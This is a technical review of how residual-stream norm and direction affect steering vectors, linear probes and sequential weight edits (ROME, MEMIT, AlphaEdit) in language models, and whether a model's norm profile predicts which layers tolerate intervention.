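Two perturbations can turn the residual stream by the same angle, change its norm by the same factor and still point in different directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared such perturbations in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. They used three sparse autoencoder features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder". In one condition they subtracted the philosophy feature with a coefficient of 1,000, and in another they subtracted all three with a coefficient of 500 each, giving a vector of norm 955. As a control, they used 50 random directions, also with a coefficient of 1,000.

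The prompts were three questions about the model's interests and three practical requests, for a tomato soup recipe, an account of how a car engine works and instructions for changing a tyre. After subtraction of all three features, some answers kept their layout but lost their content. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". A strict pattern search counted answers with such placeholders:

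| What was subtracted | Norm ratio | Cosine with original | Answers with placeholders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 0.2–6.0% |
| Three features | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.8–18.7% |
| Random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.1–0.5% |

The three-feature vector increased the stream's norm slightly less than the random vectors did, but still produced placeholders about 40 times as often. This result rests on only seven answers with placeholders, four of them from the recipe prompt. Within that prompt, the contrast was just as clear: the three-feature vector produced placeholders in 4 of 12 answers, and the random vectors in 2 of 400. The difference between one feature and three is less certain because the intervals overlap.

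Random directions also cut lexical diversity (the share of distinct words in an answer), to 65% of normal. The single feature cut it to the same level, and all three cut it to 56%. But in a smaller pilot with random directions, 31 of 40 recipes were still recognisable, with tomato or olive oil in them.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked whether any three meaningful features would have the same effect. They built five other sets of three with about the same combined length. None of the 360 answers contained placeholders, but between 8% and 54%, depending on the set, were degenerate in other ways, mainly repetition, compared with 4% for the original set. The direction of the perturbation therefore affected both the amount and kind of damage.

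The result held in two other models. In Gemma-2-2B, adding three features made 58% of the practical answers degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random vectors of the same length. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three features made 21% of answers degenerate, and subtracting one feature at matched length made 12.5% degenerate. Random directions produced no degenerate answers out of 120.

When features were added to the Llama model instead of subtracted, the standard check for loops and very short answers wrongly made random directions look the most damaging. It flagged 2.5% of the answers steered with random directions and none of those steered with features. Lexical diversity showed the least damage from random directions, at 94% of normal, compared with 79% for one feature and 42% for three.

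All the Qwen perturbations in the table were very strong. A cosine of 0.64 is a turn of 50 degrees, which takes a perpendicular dose of about 1.2. Dividing 1,000 by the average norm over the prompt tokens, 1,577, gives a dose of only 0.63. The tokens the model generated had an average norm of about 840, which gives the correct dose of about 1.2, so a few tokens with very large norms at the start of the prompt probably raised the prompt average. The experiment shows that direction matters under heavy distortion, but not how much it matters at the doses people normally use.

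Aparin and Gaintseva tested gentler perturbations. They took a spherically steered activation and rotated the part perpendicular to the concept by a further 0.2 radians (11 degrees), keeping the norm and the concept score fixed. Random rotations raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, while rotations towards directions along which activations naturally vary a lot raised it by 32% to 43%. Each figure is an average over only two combinations of model and dataset, but the result agrees with the experiment on features. A layer that tolerates a random vector well could therefore still break under a meaningful one at the same relative dose.

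### What scale does to a probe

A layer is "safe" for probing if the probe's results there aren't misleading. Growth in the activation norm can mislead researchers when they compare probes across layers, even if that growth carries no information about the concept being probed.

The usual linear probe minimises its errors plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\sum_i \ell(w \cdot h_i + b,\; y_i) + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

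Suppose that a later layer held exactly the same activations, multiplied by $k$. The weight vector $w/k$ would then give every example the same score as before, at a penalty of only

$$\lambda\left\|\frac{w}{k}\right\|^2 = \frac{\lambda\|w\|^2}{k^2}.$$

If activations are 10 times larger, a fixed $\lambda$ is 100 times weaker. (A penalty on the absolute values of the weights would be 10 times weaker.) In least-squares regression on a single coordinate $x$, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight by

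$$\frac{\sum x_i^2}{\sum x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

With 100 examples and $\lambda = 1$, the probe keeps half of its unpenalized weight if the examples have typical size 0.1, and 99% if they have typical size 1. In a real probe with thousands of coordinates, the penalty also changes the relative sizes of the weights, and so which examples the probe gets right.

The late probe can look better or worse. A weak penalty helps if the signal is faint and examples are plentiful, but it lets the probe fit noise if examples are few. Either way, two layers that contain identical information would give different accuracies. Training without a penalty doesn't avoid the problem if every layer gets the same learning rate and number of gradient steps. Activations that are $k$ times larger make each step change the weights $k$ times as much, and they also multiply the effect of that change on the scores by $k$,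 so the scores move $k^2$ times as far. For $k = 10$, the late probe learns 100 times faster or fails to converge.

Large coordinates cause the same problem within a layer. To change a probe's score by 1, a coordinate that typically varies by 100 needs a weight of 0.01, whereas one that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1. The squared penalty on the weight is 10,000 times smaller for the large coordinate, so the probe will tend to use it even if the small one predicts the label better.

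In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for five emotions in text, audio and images, and assigned each activation to the emotion with the nearest average. Accuracy was only 0.24 to 0.40, compared with 0.20 for guessing, because one or two directions of large variation dominated all five averages. After whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, accuracy rose above 0.90. Someone who looked only at the raw activations could wrongly conclude that the model hardly represented emotion.

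Dividing a whole layer by its typical norm equalises the penalty across layers but leaves the large coordinates dominant. Dividing each activation by its own norm also leaves them dominant, and it discards the norm. Standardising each coordinate stops the large ones from dominating, and whitening also corrects for large variation spread over many coordinates. But whitening needs many examples. Wang and colleagues fitted it on at most 125 activations per medium, which can vary along no more than 124 directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional space. For comparing layers, a reasonable default is usually to standardise each coordinate on the training examples and choose $\lambda$ separately for each layer on held-out data.

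Moving a probe from one layer to another is even riskier. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes that used early activations to predict whether a model would answer correctly were wrong about 83% of the time when applied to late layers. A change of scale alone could push all scores to one side of the threshold, but if the classes were equally common, the error would then be 50%. The higher error suggests that the direction itself had changed, although according to the paper, a general shift in the activations could have contributed.

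Even a well-scaled probe may detect something other than the property it is labeled with. The models in that study answered almost all contradictions wrongly and did well on entailments, so the probe may have detected which answer the model was about to give rather than how it reasoned. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot control models, gives a simpler example. If a red mug is the only target object in the training data, a probe for the target's height may learn only to track the height of the red mug.

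### Where a concept is easiest to read and where steering works

Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. This would save compute if it worked, since training a probe takes much less compute than generating and judging text at every layer.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa had to steer at layer 22 to move the model's completion of "Big Ben is located in" towards Paris; steering at layer 13 had no effect. Because the probe's accuracy was high at every layer, it couldn't be used to choose where to steer. The high accuracy may also have meant little, because if the probe classified the same prompts that produced the steering vectors, most of them belonged to one class, and always choosing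 that class would have been right 88% to 99% of the time.

Accuracy under the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, was a better guide. It was zero up to layer 15 and rose steeply from about layer 18. Across layers, its rank correlation with the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the task. But every task had a one-token answer, and Billa measured success by the probability of that token. This measure favours late layers, as does the word-based measure of Wu and colleagues, and it also favours the logit lens. Steering at the middle layer of a small Llama model did work for refusal, which doesn't depend on a single word.

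Billa also measured each layer's sensitivity to small random perturbations, dividing the change in output by the perturbation's length. This division makes layers with a large norm look robust. For arithmetic prompts, sensitivity fell from 699 at layer 22 to 415 at layer 24. Khan and colleagues give norms of about 75 and 188 for those layers of the same model. Multiplying each sensitivity by its layer's norm gives the response to perturbations of equal size relative to the norm, and by that measure layer 24 is about 1.5 times as sensitive as layer 22. The prompts and perhaps the layer numbering differ between the two studies, so only the reversal is informative, not the exact ratio.

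Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every vector to the stream's norm, at a relative dose of 0.12. They steered three models that accept text, sound and images, and scored the resulting text with an emotion classifier. They trained their probes on emotions in sound or images and tested them on text. The table also includes two speech models from *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), which probed Whisper for speakers' sex or gender and HuBERT for their age. The correlations are between probe accuracy and steering success across layers, and those for the speech models are rank correlations.

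| Model | Most accurate probe | Most effective steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | Layer 27 | Layer 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | Layer 25 | Layer 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | Layer 10 | Layer 19 | 0.36 |
| Whisper | Layer 9 | Layer 23 | 0.00 |
| HuBERT | Layer 13 | Layer 12 | 0.64 |

The best layer for reading was therefore the best for steering, or next to it, in only one of the five models. Wang and colleagues report that steering in the right place was 26 times as effective as steering at the layer with the best probe, but this figure compares four layers with one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, while adding it only at layer 27 raised it by 0.02. Adding it only at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect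 at layer 27. With 30 prompts, the intervals for those two single layers overlap, and both ratios are unstable because the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero.

Their data also support probes more than their conclusion suggests. They had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.30 would be evidence of a separation, but none of the three models had a correlation that low. They relied instead on a second criterion, a gap of at least five layers between the two peaks. But the position of a peak means little if the curve is nearly flat around it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, which was the best layer for steering. A rule that chose the earliest layer with nearly full accuracy would have picked that layer. The same rule would fail in MiniCPM-o, where the probe peaked nine layers before the best layer for steering.

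Wang and colleagues call the range of best steering layers, from 48% to 74% of the depth, an architectural invariant. Three models are too few to establish that, especially since steering MiniCPM-o at four layers had no detectable effect on joy. Steering also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's perplexity by 49%, from 5.62 to 8.39, but the automatic check for degenerate text flagged nothing.

A probe can succeed at a layer where steering fails, because it detects information whether or not later layers use it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models know who is meant to leave in sentences like "Mary persuaded John to leave". Qwen3-0.6B-Base answered one type of question correctly 37.5% of the time, but a probe at layer 18 recovered the right person 91.7% of the time. Copying activations from one run into another had the largest effect at the probe's best layer in base models and ten layers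 later in instruction-tuned ones, so a layer chosen on a base model may be wrong for the chat model built from it.

Later layers can also undo a change made where the probe is accurate. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered with probe weights near layer 9, where its probes were close to their best. The change was visible at that layer but disappeared within a few layers and did not affect the output. Steering over a range of layers did change the output. The paper attributes the loss to the model repairing itself. Growth in the activation norm would also have diluted the change.

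The layers where steering works also depend on which tokens are steered. *Line of Sight* (2025) added vectors to image tokens in a vision-language model and found that they worked best in early layers and lost their effect with depth. The vectors had the same length at every layer, so growing activation norms could explain part of the decline. But the paper also zeroed the image tokens layer by layer to see where the model needs them, a test that doesn't depend on vector length. It proposes that late layers no longer use the image tokens, in which case steering them there would be ineffective at any vector length.

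## Weight edits and the scale of the layers they change

A weight edit's contribution to the residual stream varies with the input, unlike that of a basic steering vector. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the best-known method for editing single facts. ROME is a locate-then-edit method, which means it looks for the place where a model stores a fact and changes the weights there.

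### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore a recorded activation at one token and layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

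On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

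They then treated such an MLP as a store of keys and values (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). The key $k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the MLP's second matrix $W$ turns it into the value $v = Wk$, which the MLP writes to the residual stream. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

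- $k_*$ is the key for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over short texts that end with that name.
- $Wk_*$ is the value that the MLP currently writes for this key.
- $v_*$ is the new value. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output, while keeping the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones.
- $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions are common among keys.

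The new matrix maps the key $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small along common key directions, so other inputs produce nearly the same output as before.

When ROME edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of 7,500 tests on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the 18th of the model's 48 layers.

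### Which parts of the formula depend on scale

The norm of the residual stream has no direct effect on $k_*$, because the MLP reads a normalised copy of the stream. It does affect $v_*$, since a longer stream needs a longer vector to turn it by the same angle. If we ignore $C$, the size of the update is

$$\|\hat W - W\|_F = \frac{\|v_* - Wk_*\|}{\|k_*\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. With a key of norm 10 and a required change of norm 20 in the output, the update has norm 2. If the output had to change by 160 instead, because the stream was eight times as long, the update would have norm 16. Keys twice as long would halve either figure.

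However, the relevant norm may be the one at the later layer that reads the new information, because growth of the stream dilutes an edit just as it dilutes a steering vector. Unlike a fixed steering coefficient, ROME can also adapt to the scale of any layer, because it searches for a new $v_*$ wherever it makes the edit.

### Do traced locations show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the largest average tracing effects were also layers where editing worked well on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same holds for individual facts. For example, if tracing places one fact at layer 6 and another at layer 18, an edit at layer 6 might work better for the first fact than for the second.

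The study used ROME to edit 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J could recall correctly, editing each fact at nine different layers. It measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

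The 94.7% may mainly reflect ROME's failure at the last layer tested, since it averaged above 96% at each of the other eight. Success on paraphrases is a better test because it varied more. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The conclusion also held when the model, dataset or tracing method changed. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the variance explained in the main success score.

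Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. Their suggestion is compatible with the averages Meng and colleagues reported. Early-to-middle layers may be good places to edit in general, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose among them.

The same experiments also measured side effects. For ROME, the choice of layer explained only 1.1% of the variance in how well the model's answers about similar subjects were preserved. Another test checked whether the model still described the edited subject correctly in other respects, since changing an island's location might make the model treat the island as a university campus. Edits to later layers generally did better on this test, roughly the reverse of the trend for edit success. The best layer therefore depends partly on which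 side effect matters most. The experiments used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Newer ways of choosing where to edit

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) accept that tracing a model before editing is a poor guide, and instead study what changes after an edit. They divide the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP, then compare edited and unedited models. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in middle and late layers, even when the edit had changed an earlier MLP.

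They used this result to choose layers for a steering method called MEGA. The table compares MEGA with ROME and with SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the last layer. Each score is the average of several measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Popular dataset tests whether an edit carries over to related facts.

| Method | CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | CounterFact, LLaMA2-7B | Popular, GPT-2 XL | Popular, LLaMA2-7B |
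|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| SAKE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| MEGA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The results provide little support for this way of choosing layers. MEGA beat last-layer steering by at most 0.04, in tests of only 120 edits per dataset. Most of its lead over ROME on CounterFact came from prompts that cast doubt on the edited fact, so that lead may reflect the difference between steering and weight editing. The best range of layers in GPT-2 XL also changed with the dataset, from layers 15–40 on one to layers 31–47 on another.

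*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses scale in choosing what to edit, but only to correct for it. The method turns steering vectors into small weight edits spread over attention heads and MLP neurons. Because typical output sizes vary across layers, it ranks these components by the cosine between their average output and the steering vector. For example, if one component has an average output of norm 40 and a cosine of 0.1, and another has norm 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the first has a larger projection onto the steering vector (4 versus 1.6), but the second gets a larger edit because its cosine is higher.

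The correction is incomplete, though, because two components with the same cosine get updates of the same Frobenius norm even if one writes to a stream with a much larger norm. The edit would change that stream's direction less, unless the component also received larger inputs.

### What thousands of edits do to a matrix

A model that has to stay up to date needs many edits, and these accumulate in the same few matrices. Suppose a matrix has norm 100 and receives 10,000 updates of norm 1. If the updates are perpendicular to the matrix and to one another, their squares add:

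$$\sqrt{100^2 + 10{,}000 \times 1^2} \approx 141.$$

If all of them point in the same direction as the matrix, the norm becomes $100 + 10{,}000 = 10{,}100$. Even a very slight alignment between updates makes a large difference:

| Average cosine between updates | Norm after 10,000 updates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 141 |
| 0.0002 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1,010 |
| 1, and aligned with the matrix | 10,100 |

Real edits raise the norm well above what a perpendicular edit would. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL. All four increased the norm of the edited matrices, while unedited layers stayed the same and performance on other tasks fell.

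Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, also measured the effect on activations. They made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, with two successors of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, here layers 4 to 8. AlphaEdit adds a projection meant to protect existing knowledge. The norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

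To see how editing affected the residual stream, they added up the norms of all sublayer outputs and calculated each layer's share. Layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%.

These shares probably understate how far MEMIT's edits came to dominate. Llama-3-8B has 64 sublayers, 59 of them unedited. If those 59 split the remaining 15% equally and all outputs were perpendicular, the sum of the edited outputs would be more than 20 times as long as the sum of the others. After normalisation, later layers would then receive very little of what the unedited layers had written.

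Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and argue that it explains why the edits succeed: a larger output lets the edited layers override the rest of the model. To test whether the growth does harm, they added a penalty to MEMIT's objective. If $k_0$ stands for keys whose outputs should stay the same and $k_e$ for keys to edit, the new matrix minimises

$$\lambda_p \sum \|\hat W k_0 - W_0 k_0\|^2 + \sum \|\hat W k_e - v_e\|^2 + \lambda_n \|\hat W - W_0\|_F^2 .$$

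The last term limits how far the matrix can move from its starting point $W_0$. The researchers also tried stopping the search for each new value as soon as the new answer became the most probable one. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits.

| Method | New fact preferred | Also in paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected | Text entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 373 |
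| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 561 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 367 |
| With both | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 524 |

Each of the three percentages comes from comparing the probabilities of two answers, so a ruined model would score about 50% on each, as plain MEMIT did. Low text entropy means the text is repetitive.

The norm penalty improved all three percentages. This is good evidence that growth in the norm does harm, and it counts against the claim that edits succeed because of that growth, since more of them succeeded when the norm grew less. The penalty left the text as repetitive as before, but early stopping fixed most of the repetition, so growth in the norm can't be the only problem. On six general tasks, Llama-3-8B held its performance well only with both the penalty and early stopping, and the penalty helped less when Gupta and colleagues combined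 it with AlphaEdit.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why edited matrices grow so fast. Leaving out $C$, an edit removes the old value for one key and writes the new value in its place. The rest of the matrix is orthogonal to both, so the squared norm changes by exactly the difference between them:

$$\|W_n\|_F^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + \frac{\|v_{\mathrm{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

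The norm therefore rises only if the new value is longer than the old one. With keys of norm 10, old values of norm 10 and new values of norm 20, each edit adds 3 to the squared norm, so 10,000 such edits would raise a matrix's norm from 100 to 200.

In practice, the new values get longer as the matrix grows. Liu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of old and new values both rise about linearly with the matrix's squared norm, but faster for new values. Each edit then increases the squared norm by a roughly constant percentage, so the norm grows exponentially. If the squared norm rose by 0.05% per edit, the norm would be about 12 times as large after 10,000 edits. Limiting the size of each update doesn't necessarily stop this, because the value written can still grow from one edit to the next.

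Their remedy rescales each new value to a fixed norm without changing its direction. They measure that norm with trial edits on the original model. When Llama-3-8B was edited one fact at a time, rescaling postponed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed at 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with it had still not collapsed when the test ended at about 21,000. In tests of single edits, rescaling caused almost no loss of effectiveness.

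Editing still damaged the models. The next table shows how often they preferred the true answer for similar subjects before editing and after all 20,877 edits in the CounterFact stream.

| Model | Unedited | AlphaEdit | With rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89.8% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2% | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 83.7% | 54.7% | 60.8% |

Rescaling helped in all three models, but Llama-3-8B still lost 29 percentage points. An edit could therefore keep the matrix's norm under control and still reduce capability by far more than any reasonable limit would allow.

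Other work from 2026 also aims to limit norm growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the directions that the matrix amplifies most, which restrained the growth over 10,000 edits to GPT-J. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that a group of methods for long series of edits all use the same normalisation step.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the matrix by orthogonal matrices instead of adding to it. This rotates the matrix's outputs without changing their lengths. The paper shows that the norm stays stable even after a series of random rotations. But random rotations would also send every output in the wrong direction, so a stable norm doesn't show whether the model still works.

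### Choosing a layer or detecting damage

The norm profile seems to be a poor guide to where to edit. In GPT-2 XL, the stream's norm rises steadily, with no distinctive change at the 18th layer, where ROME's edits generalised best. In GPT-J, ROME succeeded at almost every layer tested, although the norm differs several-fold between layers. Neither result rules out a weak relationship, since neither study compared norms with editing success. But ROME's search for $v_*$ already compensates for much of the difference in scale between layers.

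Norms are more useful after editing, when each layer can be compared with its own earlier state. An editor can record the norms of the matrices to be edited and of their outputs on a fixed set of texts before editing, then repeat both measurements after every batch of edits. The output norms are probably more sensitive. AlphaEdit only doubled the matrix norms, but layer 8's share of the total output rose sevenfold, so its output must have grown at least sevenfold unless the other layers' outputs shrank. The output probably grew more than the matrix norms because the Frobenius norm counts all input directions equally, while real keys lie mostly along a few of them.

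This check can miss serious damage. Random rotations leave the norm unchanged, and zeroing one of the critical weights described earlier can ruin a model while barely changing the matrix's norm. A large rise in output norms is a good reason to stop editing and run benchmarks, but they are still necessary even when the norms look normal.

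## Does the norm profile locate safe layers?

Detecting damage after an edit is easier than predicting which layers will tolerate an intervention. To test whether the norm profile can make that prediction, "safe" needs a more exact meaning. Suppose someone steers at layer $l$ with relative dose $\eta$. Let $G(l,\eta)$ be the gain in the target behaviour and $H_k(l,\eta)$ the loss on protected ability $k$. The layer is safe for a capability budget $\varepsilon$ and a minimum useful gain $g$ if at least one dose satisfies

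$$G(l,\eta) \ge g \quad\text{and}\quad \max_k H_k(l,\eta) \le \varepsilon .$$

These invented results show why both conditions matter:

| Layer | Relative dose | Gain in target behaviour | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 15 points | 2 points |
| 12 | 0.4 | 24 points | 9 points |
| 28 | 0.2 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 28 | 0.4 | 1 point | 1 point |

With a minimum gain of 10 points and a budget of 3, layer 12 is safe because a dose of 0.2 meets both conditions. Steering at layer 28 does little harm at these doses, but only because it has almost no effect. A norm profile is the same whichever behaviour someone wants to change, so it could at most predict the loss.

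### Steering within a capability budget

*How Far Can You Steer?* applies nearly this definition to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. It builds difference-of-means vectors at every layer and then chooses a setting in three steps:

1. Find the layer. The study steered at every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the strongest one. It kept the layer with the largest combined gain towards and away from the behaviour. Ability tests played no part in this choice.
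2. Find the coefficient. At that layer only, the study looked for the largest gain that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, it applied the budget to the lower end of the 95% interval for each change in accuracy.
3. Fix both choices and test them on new questions.

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 combinations. A combination passed if the target effect was still clear on the new questions and all three abilities stayed within the allowed limit.

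| Budget | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the strictest budget, the target effect held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but the abilities stayed within the budget in only 9. The survival rate leaves out the 32 combinations for which no coefficient met the budget in the first place. Of all 56 combinations, only 16% survived.

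According to the paper, its low survival rate may partly reflect statistical uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. If steering changed 4% of a model's answers, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy would stay the same, but with 1,500 questions the 95% interval would extend about one point either way. The setting would then fail a one-point budget about half the time on each benchmark, and would pass all three only about one time in eight if the errors were independent. The ranking of the models also changed with the budget. Mistral kept 4 of its 5 usable settings under the one-point budget, but only 8 of 14 under the three-point budget, the lowest survival rate of any model.

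Whether a setting counts as safe also depends on which abilities the budget protects. The settings chosen for the three-point budget raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average and lowered maths accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 10.2 points. The maths figure is imprecise, since the test had only 64 questions and the decrease was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. But an average loss of 10 points would be large for anyone relying on the three protected tests.

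The effect of steering on the target behaviour can also depend on the test. The study chose its settings using questions with two possible answers, then had a language model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Without steering, sycophancy scored 2.29. Steering to reduce it lowered the score to 1.35, and steering to increase it raised the score to 2.77. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was meant to increase it or reduce it.

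The study measured loss of ability only at the layers it had already chosen for their effect on behaviour. Those layers were between about a third and half of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, and 60% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The results therefore show how far one can steer at those layers, but not whether other layers would have been safer. The search for layers also didn't keep steering strength equal relative to the norm of the residual stream, because a coefficient of 1 added a vector of the average length for that layer, whatever the stream's norm was.

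### The case for using the norm profile

The argument that norms show where to intervene can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

- Researchers can measure the norm profile reliably.
- The damage from an intervention depends on its relative dose.
- At equal relative dose, damage differs between layers in a way that the norm profile predicts.
- Therefore, the norm profile shows which layers tolerate intervention.

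Researchers can measure the profile without serious difficulty, as long as they handle the first token and other massive activations separately and say which summary statistic they use.

There is also good evidence that damage depends on relative dose. Across the 56 settings for the three-point budget, *How Far Can You Steer?* found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the dose and the rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text, and correlations of 0.56 to 0.91 within single models. The correlation with losses on GSM8K was weaker, at 0.47 to 0.53 within models. The chosen layers in any one model were at most four layers apart, so differences between layers can't explain much of this relationship. Direction matters too, since some directions did far more damage than others in the experiments with matched norms and angles.

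However, if damage depends on relative dose, comparing layers at a fixed vector length will make high-norm layers look safer than they are. Suppose all layers are equally fragile and damage is proportional to the square of the dose. For small doses, the square relationship roughly holds for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones. If the stream's norm rises from 10 at an early layer to 40 at a late one, a vector of norm 4 has a dose of 0.4 at the early layer and 0.1 at the late one, where it does one-sixteenth as much damage. The late layer would therefore look much safer, but a vector of norm 16 would do as much damage there as the norm-4 vector does at the early layer.

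Calculating the dose therefore requires the norm profile. The profile could locate safe layers only if it also predicted the differences between layers that remain when the doses are equal.

### Equal doses at different layers

One theoretical reason to doubt that the norm profile locates safe layers is that engineers can give a pre-norm model almost any norm profile without changing its predictions. For example, they could halve the residual stream after layer 10 and halve everything that later layers add to it. Each later sublayer would still receive the same normalised input, and the final normalisation would remove the difference in scale.

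More generally, let $u_l$ be everything that layer $l$ writes, and choose any positive scale factor $s_l$ for each layer. Replace the usual update, $h_{l+1} = h_l + u_l$, with

$$h'_{l+1} = \frac{s_{l+1}}{s_l}\left(h'_l + s_l u_l\right), \qquad h'_0 = s_0 h_0 .$$

The new stream is then $h'_l = s_l h_l$ at every layer. It has the same direction as before, so each sublayer computes the same thing. If the norms were 10, 20 and 40 at three layers, scale factors of 1, ½ and ¼ would make all of them 10.

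A steering vector of norm 4 at the third layer has a relative dose of 0.1 in the original model. In the rescaled model, a vector in the same direction with norm 1 has the same relative dose and changes the predictions by the same amount, except for the effect of the tiny constant in the normalisation formula. At a given relative dose, the damage at each layer is therefore the same whether rescaling makes the norm profile rise, fall or stay flat.

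A large norm can't itself make a layer tolerant, but it could still be a useful sign of tolerance if training tends to produce both together. For instance, norm growth depends partly on relative updates, which rescaling leaves unchanged. If layers with small relative updates also respond less to steering, an ordinary model's norm profile might provide some indirect information about damage, though only experiments can show whether it does.

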